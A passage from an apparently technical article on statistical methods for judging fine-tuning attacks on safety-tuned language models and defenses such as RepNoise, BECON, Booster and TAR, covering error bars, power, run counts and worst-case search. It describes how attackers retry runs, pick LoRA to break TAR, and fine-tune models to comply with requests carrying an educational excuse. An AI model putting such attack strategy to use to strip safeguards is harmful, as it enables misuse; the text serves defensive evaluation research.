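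Pooling assumes that the runs are independent. RepNoise scored lowest with its first seed and highest with its second in both settings that Nguyen and colleagues reran. If a seed tends to have similar effects across settings, those six runs contain less information than six runs with six different seeds.

### When some runs fail and others recover fully

All of these methods are unreliable when outcomes split into two groups. If half of all runs end near 25% and half near 65%, three runs all land in the same group a quarter of the time, and five runs do so about 6% of the time. Both the *t* interval and the bootstrap then give a very narrow interval around 25% or 65% that misses the true average of 45%. In the remaining cases, the *t* interval is wide enough to include 45%.

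If only one run in twenty succeeds, five runs will usually all fail. The resulting interval is very narrow and misses the true average of 27% by only about two points.

When runs divide clearly into successes and failures, it is better to count the successes and calculate an interval for the success rate. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for yes-or-no results, still has a sensible width when every result is the same. With no successes in five runs, the interval is 0% to 43%. If a successful run would score 65% and a failed one 25%, the average score could be anywhere from 25% to 42%. A *t* interval on five nearly equal scores would be far too narrow to reflect that uncertainty.

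A hierarchical model needs a distribution with the right shape. A single beta distribution can have peaks at 0% and 100%, but not at 25% and 65%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses mixtures of beta distributions to evaluate AI systems on small budgets, and a mixture can have two peaks anywhere. But five runs are too few to estimate where both peaks are and what share of runs belongs to each, so the result would again depend mostly on the prior.

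### What different error bars mean

Papers often report a result as "32.3 ± 14.8" or draw a bar around it without defining the range. The same three RepNoise runs give very different ranges depending on the definition. The percentages in this table assume normally distributed scores.

| Error bar | RepNoise at 20 epochs (%) | Chance of containing the true average, 3 runs | Chance of containing the true average, 5 runs | Effect of adding runs |
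|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ± one standard deviation | 17.5 to 47.2 | 77% | 91% | Settles at the true spread |
| Mean ± one standard error | 23.8 to 40.9 | 58% | 63% | Shrinks |
| Minimum to maximum | 15.7 to 44.4 | 75% | 94% | Widens |
| 95% *t* interval | −4.5 to 69.2 | 95% | 95% | Shrinks |

The standard deviation is useful for judging what the next attack might do, and the standard error for judging the average. The standard error is always smaller, so a paper that shows standard errors without labeling them can make an unstable defense look consistent. Readers can convert a standard error back into a standard deviation by multiplying it by the square root of the number of runs, but only if the paper reports that number.

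Minimum-to-maximum bars show observed results and can't include impossible values. But they widen with more runs, so a study with twenty seeds can look less reliable than one with three. The bars that Fraser and colleagues drew over five seeds work fairly well as intervals for the average, with about 94% coverage, but coverage would be only 75% with three seeds.

The source of variation in an error bar matters as much as the type of bar. Fraser and colleagues labelled which of their bars showed variation across repeated scorings of one model and which showed variation across seeds. Without these labels, a reader could mistake the noise in one model's responses for the spread between attacks. According to the conference checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error and which sources of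 variation it captures, and they should avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

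## How many runs does it take to show that one defense beats another?

Separate confidence intervals for two defenses can overlap even when the difference is real, so they do not settle which defense is better. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend calculating an interval for the difference itself. The number of runs needed to show a difference depends on its size and on how much results vary between runs.

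Suppose a team attacks each of two defended models *n* times, and both have a run-to-run spread of *σ*. The difference between the two average ASRs then has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap varies around the true difference *δ*, and 80% of the time it falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. So for 80% power, *δ* has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, which gives

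*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(*σ*/*δ*)² ≈ 15.7(*σ*/*δ*)².

This assumes that the team already knows the spread. A *t* test estimates the spread from the same runs, so it needs slightly more runs. The table shows the number of runs per defense needed to detect a true difference of 10 points.

| Run-to-run spread (points) | Runs per defense, formula | Runs per defense, *t* test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
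| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 15 | 36 | 37 |
| 20 | 63 | 64 |

BECON's spread at 20 epochs was about 2 points, and RepNoise's spreads at its two retested settings were about 15 and 20 points. A spread of 5 points is typical of the more variable results on undefended models.

The number of runs needed is proportional to the square of *σ*/*δ*, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on reinforcement learning for language models, applies the same formula to a spread of 5 points and gets 16 seeds per condition for a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* measured a spread of about 4.4 points when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model with LoRA. At 90% power, which takes about a third more runs than 80%, it needed 11 seeds per condition to detect a 6.3-point effect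 and 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect.

These counts are for comparing two released models. To compare two methods, the team has to build a new defended model for every run, and *σ* then includes the variation between builds. The 128 attacks in the bottom row would take about 13 hours at the 0.10 hours per attack in the Booster experiments, and building 128 Booster models at 1.86 hours each would take about another 238 hours.

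### What three, five and ten runs can detect

The number of runs is often already fixed, either by the budget or because the study is finished. The same calculation in reverse then gives the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference the study has an 80% chance of detecting.

| Runs per defense | Minimum detectable difference, in spreads | Spread of 2 points | Spread of 5 points | Spread of 15 points | Spread of 20 points |
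|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.07 | 6.1 | 15.4 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| 5 | 2.02 | 4.0 | 10.1 | 30.4 | 40.5 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 19.9 | 26.5 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 13.6 | 18.2 |

With three runs per defense and a spread of 15 points, a study can reliably detect only a difference of about 46 points or more, which is roughly the gap between a defense that works and one that does nothing.

Three runs per method are enough when the difference between methods is large compared with the spread between seeds. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of training a small language model, with three seeds each. On four measures, the averages differed by 7 to 12 times that spread, and the *p*-values were between 0.003 and 0.008.

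Differences between competing methods are usually much smaller. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated minimum detectable differences for GLUE, a set of language tests. The smallest test, with 147 examples, could reliably detect only improvements of about 5.3 points or more in accuracy, but papers that claimed a new record on it reported an average gain of 1.7 points. These estimates account for the choice of test examples but not for variation between training runs.

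In reinforcement learning, where training varies widely between runs, Agarwal and colleagues found that papers usually reported 3 to 10 runs. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on a set of Atari games and found that reliable median scores required closer to 50 to 100 runs. They also artificially raised one algorithm's scores by 10% and compared them with the original scores. Using medians, they needed 100 runs to establish the improvement.

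Many comparisons between defenses use only one run of each. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × *σ*, so it must exceed 2.77*σ* to be significant, even if the team knows *σ* from other experiments. Nguyen and colleagues also compared BECON with Booster in the open-weight setting, using one seed for each. Booster had the lower ASR in five of the six tests that varied the number of epochs, and BECON did in five of the six that varied the learning rate. The largest gap was 3.15 points, at 20 epochs. BECON's measured spread at 20 epochs was 1.66 points. If both defenses have that spread, a single-run gap must exceed 4.6 points to be significant, so none of the twelve comparisons shows which defense is better. BECON's three-seed average at 20 epochs is lower than its first score, and using that average would cut the gap there to 1.2 points.

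Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, simulated how often comparisons between two methods go wrong, using the variation they measured in five machine learning tasks. They counted one method as better if its single score was higher by at least a typical published improvement. This rule missed about 75% of the meaningful improvements and gave false positives about 10% of the time.

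### RepNoise against BECON

When two defenses have different spreads, *σ₁* and *σ₂*, the number of runs for each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)²(*σ₁*² + *σ₂*²)/*δ*².

At 20 epochs, RepNoise's average ASR was 6.78 points higher than BECON's, with a spread of 14.84 points for RepNoise and 1.66 for BECON. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 38 runs of each defense, or about 40 with the small-sample correction.

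Nearly all the uncertainty comes from RepNoise, so splitting the runs evenly wastes many of them. The total is smallest when each defense gets runs in proportion to its spread, which here is about 42 for RepNoise and 5 for BECON. That is 47 runs, compared with 76 for an even split. More BECON runs would barely help, since RepNoise would need 38 even if we knew BECON's average exactly.

The uneven split saves even more when every run needs a newly built model. Nguyen and colleagues report that building a defended model took 2.6 hours for RepNoise and 5.7 hours for BECON. Building 38 of each would take about 315 hours, while building 42 RepNoise models and 5 BECON models would take about 138. These figures assume that the spreads stay the same across builds, which nobody has checked.

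The three existing runs of each defense provide very little information about the difference between them. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's *t* test, which allows for unequal spreads. Here it gives a *p*-value of about 0.5 and a 95% interval for the difference from about −29 to 43 points. If the true difference were 6.78 points, a study of this size would have an 8% chance of detecting it.

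However, the estimate of 38 runs is a poor basis for planning. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power from an observed result, because that result may be mostly noise. Nguyen and colleagues also chose this setting in a way that favors RepNoise. In the two later seeds alone, the gap is 16.0 points, which would take only about 9 runs per defense to detect at the same spreads. The spread is just as uncertain. With three runs, the 95% interval for RepNoise's spread starts at about 8 points and extends past the largest spread possible on the ASR scale, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from about 11 to more than 300.

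A better approach is to decide in advance what difference would matter. If a team considers anything under 10 points unimportant, it needs about 20 runs per defense with these spreads. This number still depends on the rough estimate of the spread, but no longer on the observed gap.

### Tests that don't assume a normal distribution

The *t* test assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when there are few runs and some attacks fail while others fully succeed. A permutation test avoids this assumption. If the two defenses were equivalent, any way of dividing the scores between them would be equally likely, so the test counts how many of all possible divisions give a gap at least as large as the observed one. A rank test does the same after replacing the scores with their ranks.

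With three runs of each defense, a two-sided permutation test can't reach significance at the 5% level, however large the difference. There are only 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three. Even if every run of one defense beats every run of the other, swapping the two groups gives an equally extreme division, so the *p*-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1.

| Runs | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided *p*-value |
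|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 20 | 0.100 |
| 3 against 5 | 56 | 0.036 |
| 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

For the RepNoise and BECON scores at 20 epochs, 8 of the 20 divisions give a gap at least as large as the real one, so the *p*-value is 0.40.

With three runs, the *t* test can give a much smaller *p*-value only because it assumes a particular shape for the distribution. The *p*-values of 0.003 to 0.008 in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* depend on that assumption, but the difference there is still convincing because it is many times the spread.

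Colas and colleagues checked how much the choice of statistical test matters. They took 42 runs of one reinforcement learning algorithm, whose scores seemed to form two clusters, and repeatedly drew two groups from them. Because both groups came from the same algorithm, any significant difference was a false positive. With five runs per group, Welch's test had a false positive rate slightly above the intended 5%, while a bootstrap test had a rate of about 10%.

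Bouthillier and colleagues suggest comparing how often one method beats the other instead of their averages. They treat an improvement as meaningful if a random run of the new method beats a random run of the old one at least 75% of the time. Detecting a 75% win rate with a one-sided rank test at the 5% level and 95% power takes 29 runs per method.

This measure can rank two defenses differently from the average. At the higher learning rate in the BECON paper, RepNoise's average ASR is slightly lower than BECON's, but BECON has the lower ASR in six of the nine possible pairings of a BECON run with a RepNoise run. If the true proportion were six in nine, confirming it to the same standard would take 65 runs of each defense.

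### What pairing gains

A team can often measure the difference between two defenses more precisely with the same number of runs if the two sets of results share some of their randomness, because part of it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

The easiest way is to test both defenses on the same prompts. Suppose one attacked model has an ASR of 50% and the other 40%, and each answers 440 prompts. With separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 points. With the same prompts, it depends on how often the models disagree. If only the first model complies on 15% of prompts and only the second on 5%, the standard error falls to

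√((0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²)/440) = 2.1 points.

McNemar's test, the usual test for such data, uses only the prompts where the two models disagree. Card and colleagues found that its power rises as the models agree more often.

McNemar's test compares two attacked models, though, and sharing prompts does not reduce the variation between attack runs. With five runs per defense and a spread of 15 points, that variation alone contributes a standard error of 9.5 points. Adding the prompt error brings the total to about 10.1 points with separate prompts and 9.7 with shared ones, so sharing barely helps. With a spread of 2 points, sharing prompts lowers the total from 3.6 to 2.4. It takes no extra work, so there is little reason not to do it.

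A team can also attack both defenses with the same sequence of seeds, so that each pair of runs shares a data order and the same starting values for the adapter. If *ρ* is the correlation between paired scores, then

variance of the difference within a pair = *σ₁*² + *σ₂*² − 2*ρσ₁σ₂*.

When the spreads are equal, this multiplies the required number of runs by about 1 − *ρ*. A correlation of 0.5 would halve it.

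Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing whenever possible and suggest that it does no harm when the correlation is low, which is true for large samples but not for very small ones. A paired test uses *n* differences instead of 2*n* separate scores, so it estimates the spread less precisely and needs a larger critical value. Pairing improves power only if the correlation is above about 0.56 with three runs per defense, about 0.28 with five, and about 0.12 with ten.

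There is little evidence that fine-tuning attacks on different defenses are correlated in this way. At 20 epochs, RepNoise scored lowest on the seed where BECON scored highest, so pairing would have made that comparison less precise, though three seeds are too few to conclude anything. Even a perfect correlation would reduce the number of runs needed only from 38 to 30, because BECON varies too little to cancel much of RepNoise's variation. Pairing by data order is more promising for two defenses with similar spreads, especially variants of the same method. A team can save the seeds, estimate the correlation from the first ten or so pairs, and use it to plan later studies.

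### Many defenses and many settings

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in one of every twenty comparisons where there is no real difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times with different seeds, split the runs into two groups of five, and found a significant difference between the groups (*p* = 0.0016). The test used scores from the whole course of training, which are not independent, so the *p*-value probably exaggerates the evidence. Colas and colleagues used one score per run and also found a significant difference between two sets of five runs of the same algorithm (*p* = 0.031).

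The risk of at least one false positive grows with the number of comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues compared BECON with four other defenses in 11 distinct open-weight attack settings, for a total of 44 comparisons. If the defenses did not differ and the tests were independent, testing each comparison at the 5% level would give at least one false positive about 90% of the time.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 44 comparisons, each *p*-value has to be below 0.0011. Keeping 80% power for each comparison then takes a little over twice as many runs. For example, detecting a 10-point difference with a spread of 15 points takes about 79 runs per defense instead of 37. With only five runs per defense, a rank test can't give a *p*-value below 0.008, so no difference can be significant after correcting for seven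 or more comparisons.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, gives a larger example of how correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. It compared 37 models, or 666 pairs. With 100 observations per comparison, correcting for all the pairs raised the smallest detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.28 after the correction would take almost three times as much data.

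Choosing the main comparison in advance takes fewer runs than correcting for multiple comparisons. A team might name one rival defense and one attack setting as its main test, and present the other results as exploratory. A team also doesn't need a correction if it claims superiority only when its defense is significantly better in every setting. If the defense isn't better in some setting, the team can make the false claim only if the test in that setting gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. But a defense that really is better in every setting may fail this standard unless each comparison has high power.

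### Why small studies overstate differences

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Suppose the true difference is 10 points, the spread is 15 points, and a team runs each defense five times. Power is only about 15%. With a typical estimate of the spread, the observed gap must exceed about 22 points to be significant, so a significant result will almost always overstate the true difference. Among significant results in the right direction, the average gap is about 23 points, more than twice the true value. With 37 runs per defense, that average would be about 11 points.

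A significant result can even favor the worse defense. If the true difference in this example were only 3 points, about one in five significant results would do so. Card and colleagues call this a Type S error, for sign, and call an exaggerated difference a Type M error, for magnitude.

Researchers are more likely to publish and highlight significant results. A large gap from a few highly variable runs may look more impressive than a small gap from many runs, but it is more likely to shrink when someone repeats the experiment. Anyone planning a replication should therefore expect a smaller difference than the original paper reported and use enough runs to detect it.

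### Estimating the spread with a pilot

A team needs an estimate of the spread to choose the number of runs, but it usually doesn't have one. Colas and colleagues recommend running a small pilot study to estimate the spread, then using that estimate to set the size of the main study.

They demonstrate it with two versions of a reinforcement learning algorithm that controls a simulated running robot. In a pilot with five runs each, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and Welch's test gave a *p*-value of 0.1. They calculated that five runs had a 51% chance of missing a true difference as large as the observed one, and that ten runs would reduce this to 19%. With ten runs each, the *p*-value was 0.0037. These power calculations were for a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would have needed about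 13 runs each for similar power.

Their example sets *δ* to the difference seen in the pilot, which may be exaggerated for the same reasons as any small study's result. It is safer to use the pilot only to estimate the spread and to choose *δ* on practical grounds.

Even the spread is hard to estimate from a few runs. Colas and colleagues show that a standard deviation from five runs is about 6% too low on average, and can easily be 40% too low. In one example, an error that large leads a team to plan 7 runs when it needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main study than the formula gives.

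When the spread is small, twenty pilot runs may be more than the main study needs. A team that does fewer can add a safety margin based on how uncertain its estimate of the spread is. If scores are roughly normally distributed, multiplying the planned number of runs by the following factors gives an 80% chance that the plan is large enough.

| Pilot runs | Multiply the planned number of runs by |
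|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.4 |

These factors don't protect against a pilot that misses rare successful attacks, because a multiple of a spread near zero is still near zero. When a team expects outcomes to split into two groups, it can estimate power by simulation, as Card and colleagues recommend. The team generates thousands of artificial studies with an assumed success rate and assumed scores for successful and failed attacks, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often the test detects the difference. Repeating this for several plausible success rates shows how much the estimated power depends on the assumed rate.

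The team can include the pilot runs in the final analysis if it used them only to estimate the spread. But if it checks the *p*-value after each batch and stops as soon as the value falls below 0.05, every check adds another chance of a false positive. Five evenly spaced checks raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%, so a team that wants to stop early has to use a stricter threshold at each check.

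The pilot also has to use the same attack setting as the main study. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) used six seeds to estimate how many runs it would take to compare speech recognition systems across groups of speakers. The estimate differed by more than a factor of two between two amounts of training data. For one comparison it was 94 seeds, but six runs give the answer only to an order of magnitude, so the paper interprets that figure as "more than anyone will train". RepNoise's estimated spread also differed between its two retested settings, at 14.8 and 20.1 points. If those estimates are right, a team that used a pilot at the first setting to plan a study at the second would run only a little over half as many RepNoise attacks as it needed.

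## Should a defense be judged by its average run or its worst run?

Two defenses with the same average ASR can differ in how easy they are to break. RepNoise and BECON both averaged about 33% at the higher learning rate, but RepNoise's worst run reached 46%, while BECON's reached 34%. An attacker who can repeat the attack and keep the most harmful model would do much better against RepNoise. For a customer who fine-tunes a model once, the expected ASR is about the same with either defense.

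Qi and colleagues distinguish between average-case safety, which is about whether an ordinary user is likely to weaken the safeguards by accident, and worst-case security, which is about whether any adversary can remove them on purpose. They argue that most stakeholders want both but care more about security, because misuse of a highly capable model could do critical harm.

A defense can reduce accidental harm from fine-tuning without protecting against deliberate attacks. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data, average harmfulness was 0.26 with the CRL defense and 0.35 without it. Under malicious attacks, it was 0.85 with or without the defense.

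TAR also held up in one test of harmless fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues trained a TAR-defended model on economics texts, which raised its accuracy on economics questions by 5 points and its accuracy on the biosecurity questions by only 2, from 28.1% to 30.1%. This result is useful to someone adapting the model to a similar task, but it's weak evidence about other harmless data, because Qi and colleagues restored much of the biosecurity accuracy by training on ordinary biology texts at a higher learning rate.

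### Retrying until an attack works

Suppose each attack run on a released model has a probability *q* of success, meaning that it pushes harmfulness past a threshold chosen in advance. If runs with different seeds are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

An attack that works 20% of the time therefore has a 67% chance of working at least once in five tries.

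| Chance of success per run | Within 5 tries | Within 20 tries | Within 100 tries | Average number of tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 100 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% | 20 |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 2 |

A defense that lowers the success rate from 100% to 5% multiplies the attacker's expected training time by twenty. At 0.10 hours per run, as in the Booster experiments, the time rises from six minutes to two hours. The same factor would matter more for a model that takes days to fine-tune. But only the first successful attacker has to spend this time, because that person can share the attacked model with everyone else. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that tamper resistance increases the resources an attack initially requires but that attackers can eventually get around it, and that developers cannot take back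 released weights.

An attacker can also look for a better attack instead of repeating an unreliable one. One attack on TAR sometimes failed, but it succeeded consistently after training was given a gentler start. The retry formula is therefore a conservative estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

The formula applies to one released model. If a defense method produces some models that are much stronger than others, using the average success rate overstates the benefit of retrying. Suppose half of all defended models were unbreakable and each attack on the other half had a 40% chance of success. The average success rate would be 20%, but at least one of five tries on a randomly chosen model would succeed only 46% of the time, because retrying doesn't help against the unbreakable half.

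In the fine-tuning service setting, each retry also carries a risk of getting caught. Suppose the provider detects each malicious job with probability *d*, withholds the model and closes the account, and the attacker can't open another. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

(1 − *d*)*q* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*q*).

If the provider catches 30% of jobs and every attack on the undefended model works, the attacker succeeds 70% of the time. A defense that lowers *q* to 20% reduces this to 32%. With open weights, the same defense would only delay the attacker by a few runs.

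Researchers can address both concerns by claiming resistance only up to a stated budget. Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings for safes, such as TL-15, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The equivalent for a defense would be the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of training steps and tries. We can calculate this from the fraction of runs that succeed, but not from the average ASR, because the same average could come from many mildly harmful models or a few extremely harmful ones.

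### What an unbroken record proves

Test runs can't prove that an attack never works, but they can limit how often it works. If all *n* runs fail, the 95% upper bound on *q* is the value at which that many failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For more than about twenty runs, this is close to 3/*n*.

| Runs, all failures | Upper bound on the chance of success per run | Chance of success within 5 tries at that bound |
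|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 99% |
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 20 | 14% | 53% |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 22% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 5% |

The bound for five runs is slightly higher than the 43% from the Wilson interval, which uses an approximation.

An attack that failed in all three runs could therefore still work more often than not. Even after twenty failures, we can't rule out a 53% chance that an attacker with five tries would succeed at least once. That figure is an upper bound, and someone who initially considered every value of *q* equally likely would now estimate the chance at 19%.

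The number of test runs needed is proportional to the number of tries the attacker gets. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, a team needs about 58 runs in which the attack fails for each try. That is about 290 runs for an attacker with five tries and 1,170 for one with twenty. At 0.10 hours each, 1,170 runs would take about 117 hours, which is feasible for a small model but expensive for a large one.

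SEAM withstood all twenty runs at each of five learning rates, so the upper bound on the attack's success rate is 14% at each learning rate. Combining all hundred runs gives a bound of 3%, but only for the average across the five learning rates. An attacker would use the learning rate that works best, which could still succeed in up to 14% of runs if the others never worked.

Counting successes and failures ignores how far each score was from the threshold. SEAM's scores were all very low and close together. If scores vary smoothly from run to run, the chance of a success is much lower than the 14% bound. But we can't rely on this when runs may split into failures and full recoveries, because we can then learn very little from failed runs about how harmful a successful one would be.

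Tamirisa and colleagues ran one long attack on TAR five times, each with a different data order. The attacker's training error stayed high for the first 500 steps in all five runs, then varied widely between runs up to step 1,000. This supports their revised claim that TAR resists hundreds of steps. But with only five runs, the chance that this attack succeeds within 500 steps could be as high as 45%.

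### The worst score depends on the number of runs

The worst (highest) score tends to rise as a team does more runs, which complicates using it to account for retries. The table shows how far the highest score is expected to exceed the average if scores are normally distributed. The last column is for a defense where 5% of runs recover fully and score 65%, while the rest score 25%.

| Runs | Normal scores, spread of 2 points | Normal scores, spread of 15 points | Split outcomes: expected highest score |
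|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 27% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 12.7 | 31% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 17.4 | 34% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 23.1 | 41% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 28.0 | 51% |
| 40 | 4.3 | 32.4 | 60% |

A defense's worst score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a team that attacks its defense twenty times should expect a worst score about 15 points higher than if it had attacked three times. Comparing worst scores from different numbers of runs would therefore penalize the more thorough team, so both defenses should get the same number of runs.

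### TamperBench's search for the most harmful setting

The same issue arises when a team searches over attack settings. For their benchmark, TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five with defenses, against nine attacks. For eight of the attacks, they ran 40 trials on each model. A search program chose the learning rate, training length and other settings, using the results of earlier trials to find more harmful settings. The researchers then discarded every trial in which the model's accuracy on 560 general knowledge and reasoning questions fell by more than 10% of its original value, and reported the most harmful of the rest.

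The limit on lost ability excludes models that comply with harmful requests but are too damaged to be useful. When the limit was not applied, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one attack answered 18% of the questions correctly, down from 59%.

All 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 14 of them, the most effective attack trained the model to answer when a request comes with an educational excuse. Among the five defended models, TAR had the clearest effect, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also lowered general ability from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Hossain and colleagues also built another 21 defended models, using seven defenses on each of three models, and found that none reliably resisted the attacks while staying useful.

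Each reported maximum comes from the same trial that made its setting look best, since no rerun of the winning setting with fresh seeds is described. This makes the maximum an upwardly biased estimate of the setting's typical score. The winning trial probably combined an effective setting with some luck in both training and scoring.

Suppose the average ASR varies between settings with a standard deviation of 10 points, training adds variation with a standard deviation of 5 points, and scoring adds 2 points. If all three sources are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 40 scores will be about 24.5 points above the overall average. About 19 of those points come from the setting, 4.8 from luck in training and 0.8 from luck in scoring. Testing the saved model again on new prompts would lower its expected score by 0.8 points, and retraining with a new seed would lower it by about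 5.5.

If one fine-tuning run on an open-weight model happens to produce an unusually harmful model, the attacker can keep it, and it stays harmful even if the same settings rarely produce another like it. Retesting that saved model is therefore enough to support a claim about the worst model found, but a claim about how reliably someone else could reproduce it requires runs with new seeds.

The limit on lost ability adds another source of chance. For TAR, the limit is 10% of the original 18% accuracy, or 1.8 percentage points, while the standard error of a score on 560 questions is about 1.6 points. Using the same questions before and after the attack cancels some of this error, but trials near the limit will still pass or fail partly by luck. The limit also reduces the number of trials that count. If an attack often damages a defended model, the reported maximum might come from five eligible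 trials instead of forty, which would make the defense look stronger on this measure.

None of this is likely to overturn the main result. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Their averages across the malicious attacks were almost as high, at 0.82 to 0.85, so the worst-case scores don't depend on a single lucky trial. These averages are taken over the highest scores from separate searches, so they still describe an attacker who tries many settings. Small differences are less certain. Qwen3-4B's worst-case score was 0.04 lower than its base version's, a gap that could easily be luck.

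The number of trials also varied. The larger models got 30 trials per attack instead of 40, which makes little difference to the expected maximum. One attack, which changes internal representations without changing weights, got no search because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. It appeared fairly mild on the 7 to 8 billion parameter models, but five or six tries would have taken about as much compute as the 40 trials for each of the other attacks.

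Hossain and colleagues chose each defense's settings by testing them against one weakened attack, then ran new searches for attacks on the chosen model. Without the new searches, the chosen defense would have looked better than it was, because selecting the lowest score exaggerates protection, just as selecting the highest exaggerates harm. Tuning Booster reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under the weakened attack, which used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher for every tuned defense. Booster may therefore be useful to a service that limits training, even though it fails to protect models with open weights.

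### TAR's average over 28 attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues originally tested TAR against 28 attacks and reported the average as their main result. Qi and colleagues objected that 20 of those attacks used the same biology dataset and differed only in details such as the learning rate, optimizer and batch size. Only two used LoRA, and both teams found that LoRA largely broke TAR. The most effective method therefore made up only 7% of the average.

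Even if the two LoRA attacks succeeded, they could have little effect on the average. Suppose they restored biosecurity accuracy to the undefended model's 70.5%, while the 26 full fine-tuning attacks left it at 28.1%. The average would be 31.1%, only 3 points higher than if every attack had failed. Giving LoRA and full fine-tuning equal weight would raise it to 49.3%. Either average would mislead someone who wanted to know whether an attacker could break the model, since the attacker would use LoRA.

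There is still a reasonable case for reporting the average. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that testing against many attacks lets researchers measure gradual progress, and they kept adding attacks that broke earlier versions of TAR. In their revised paper, average biosecurity accuracy after an attack was 35.2% with TAR and 61% to 66% with the four other methods they compared. TAR stops many attacks that defeat the others, which is useful evidence for someone developing a better defense, even if TAR itself isn't secure.

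The revised paper still has this imbalance. Of its 26 attacks, 20 share a dataset and two use LoRA, though the paper acknowledges that TAR's resistance to methods like LoRA varies. It also reports each attack's result separately, which makes weak points easier to find. But each result is an average over three seeds, so one full success and two complete failures would appear as about 42%.

Similar attacks also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If the results of *m* attacks have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is only as precise as an average of

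*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent attacks. With a correlation of 0.8, which is only an illustration, twenty attacks would be worth about 1.2 independent ones.

The attacks used to build a defense can also resemble the ones used to test it. Tamirisa and colleagues added a simulated attack to TAR's training, one that uses harmless data and then the restricted biology data. Average accuracy across all 26 test attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. For the two test attacks that combined the same kinds of data, it fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. This is a real improvement against those attacks, but it also means the average depends on how closely the test attacks match the simulated ones, none of which used LoRA.

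Correcting for correlation would widen the confidence interval but wouldn't make the attacks a representative sample. Researchers choose which settings to test, and attackers look for settings the researchers missed. If all 28 attacks had failed, the formula for unbroken records would give an upper bound of about 10% on the success rate, but only for new attacks drawn at random from the same population, with independent results. For example, 26 failures with full fine-tuning would be very weak evidence about whether attacks using LoRA would succeed.

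## What do published defense papers report, and which claims does that support?

Readers can check a defense paper's claims only if it reports how many attacks the researchers ran, what changed between them and how they scored the results. The table below lists these details for four defense papers and one independent evaluation. TAR, SEAM and BECON add protection to an existing model. In the fourth defense paper, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. In the independent evaluation, *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower and colleagues attacked six defenses from other teams.

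These five papers are a convenience sample, so they can't show how common any practice is. The sample leaves out most of the field, including the original RepNoise and Booster papers. "Not stated" means that neither the main text nor the description of the experiment gives the detail.

| Paper | Attack seeds | Defense seeds | Test items | Judge | Check on the judge | Error bars | Smallest difference called an improvement |
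|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, 2024 preprint (Tamirisa and colleagues) | Not stated | Not stated | 3,668 multiple-choice questions; number of refusal prompts not stated | None for the questions; not stated for refusals | Not stated | None | 8.6 points |
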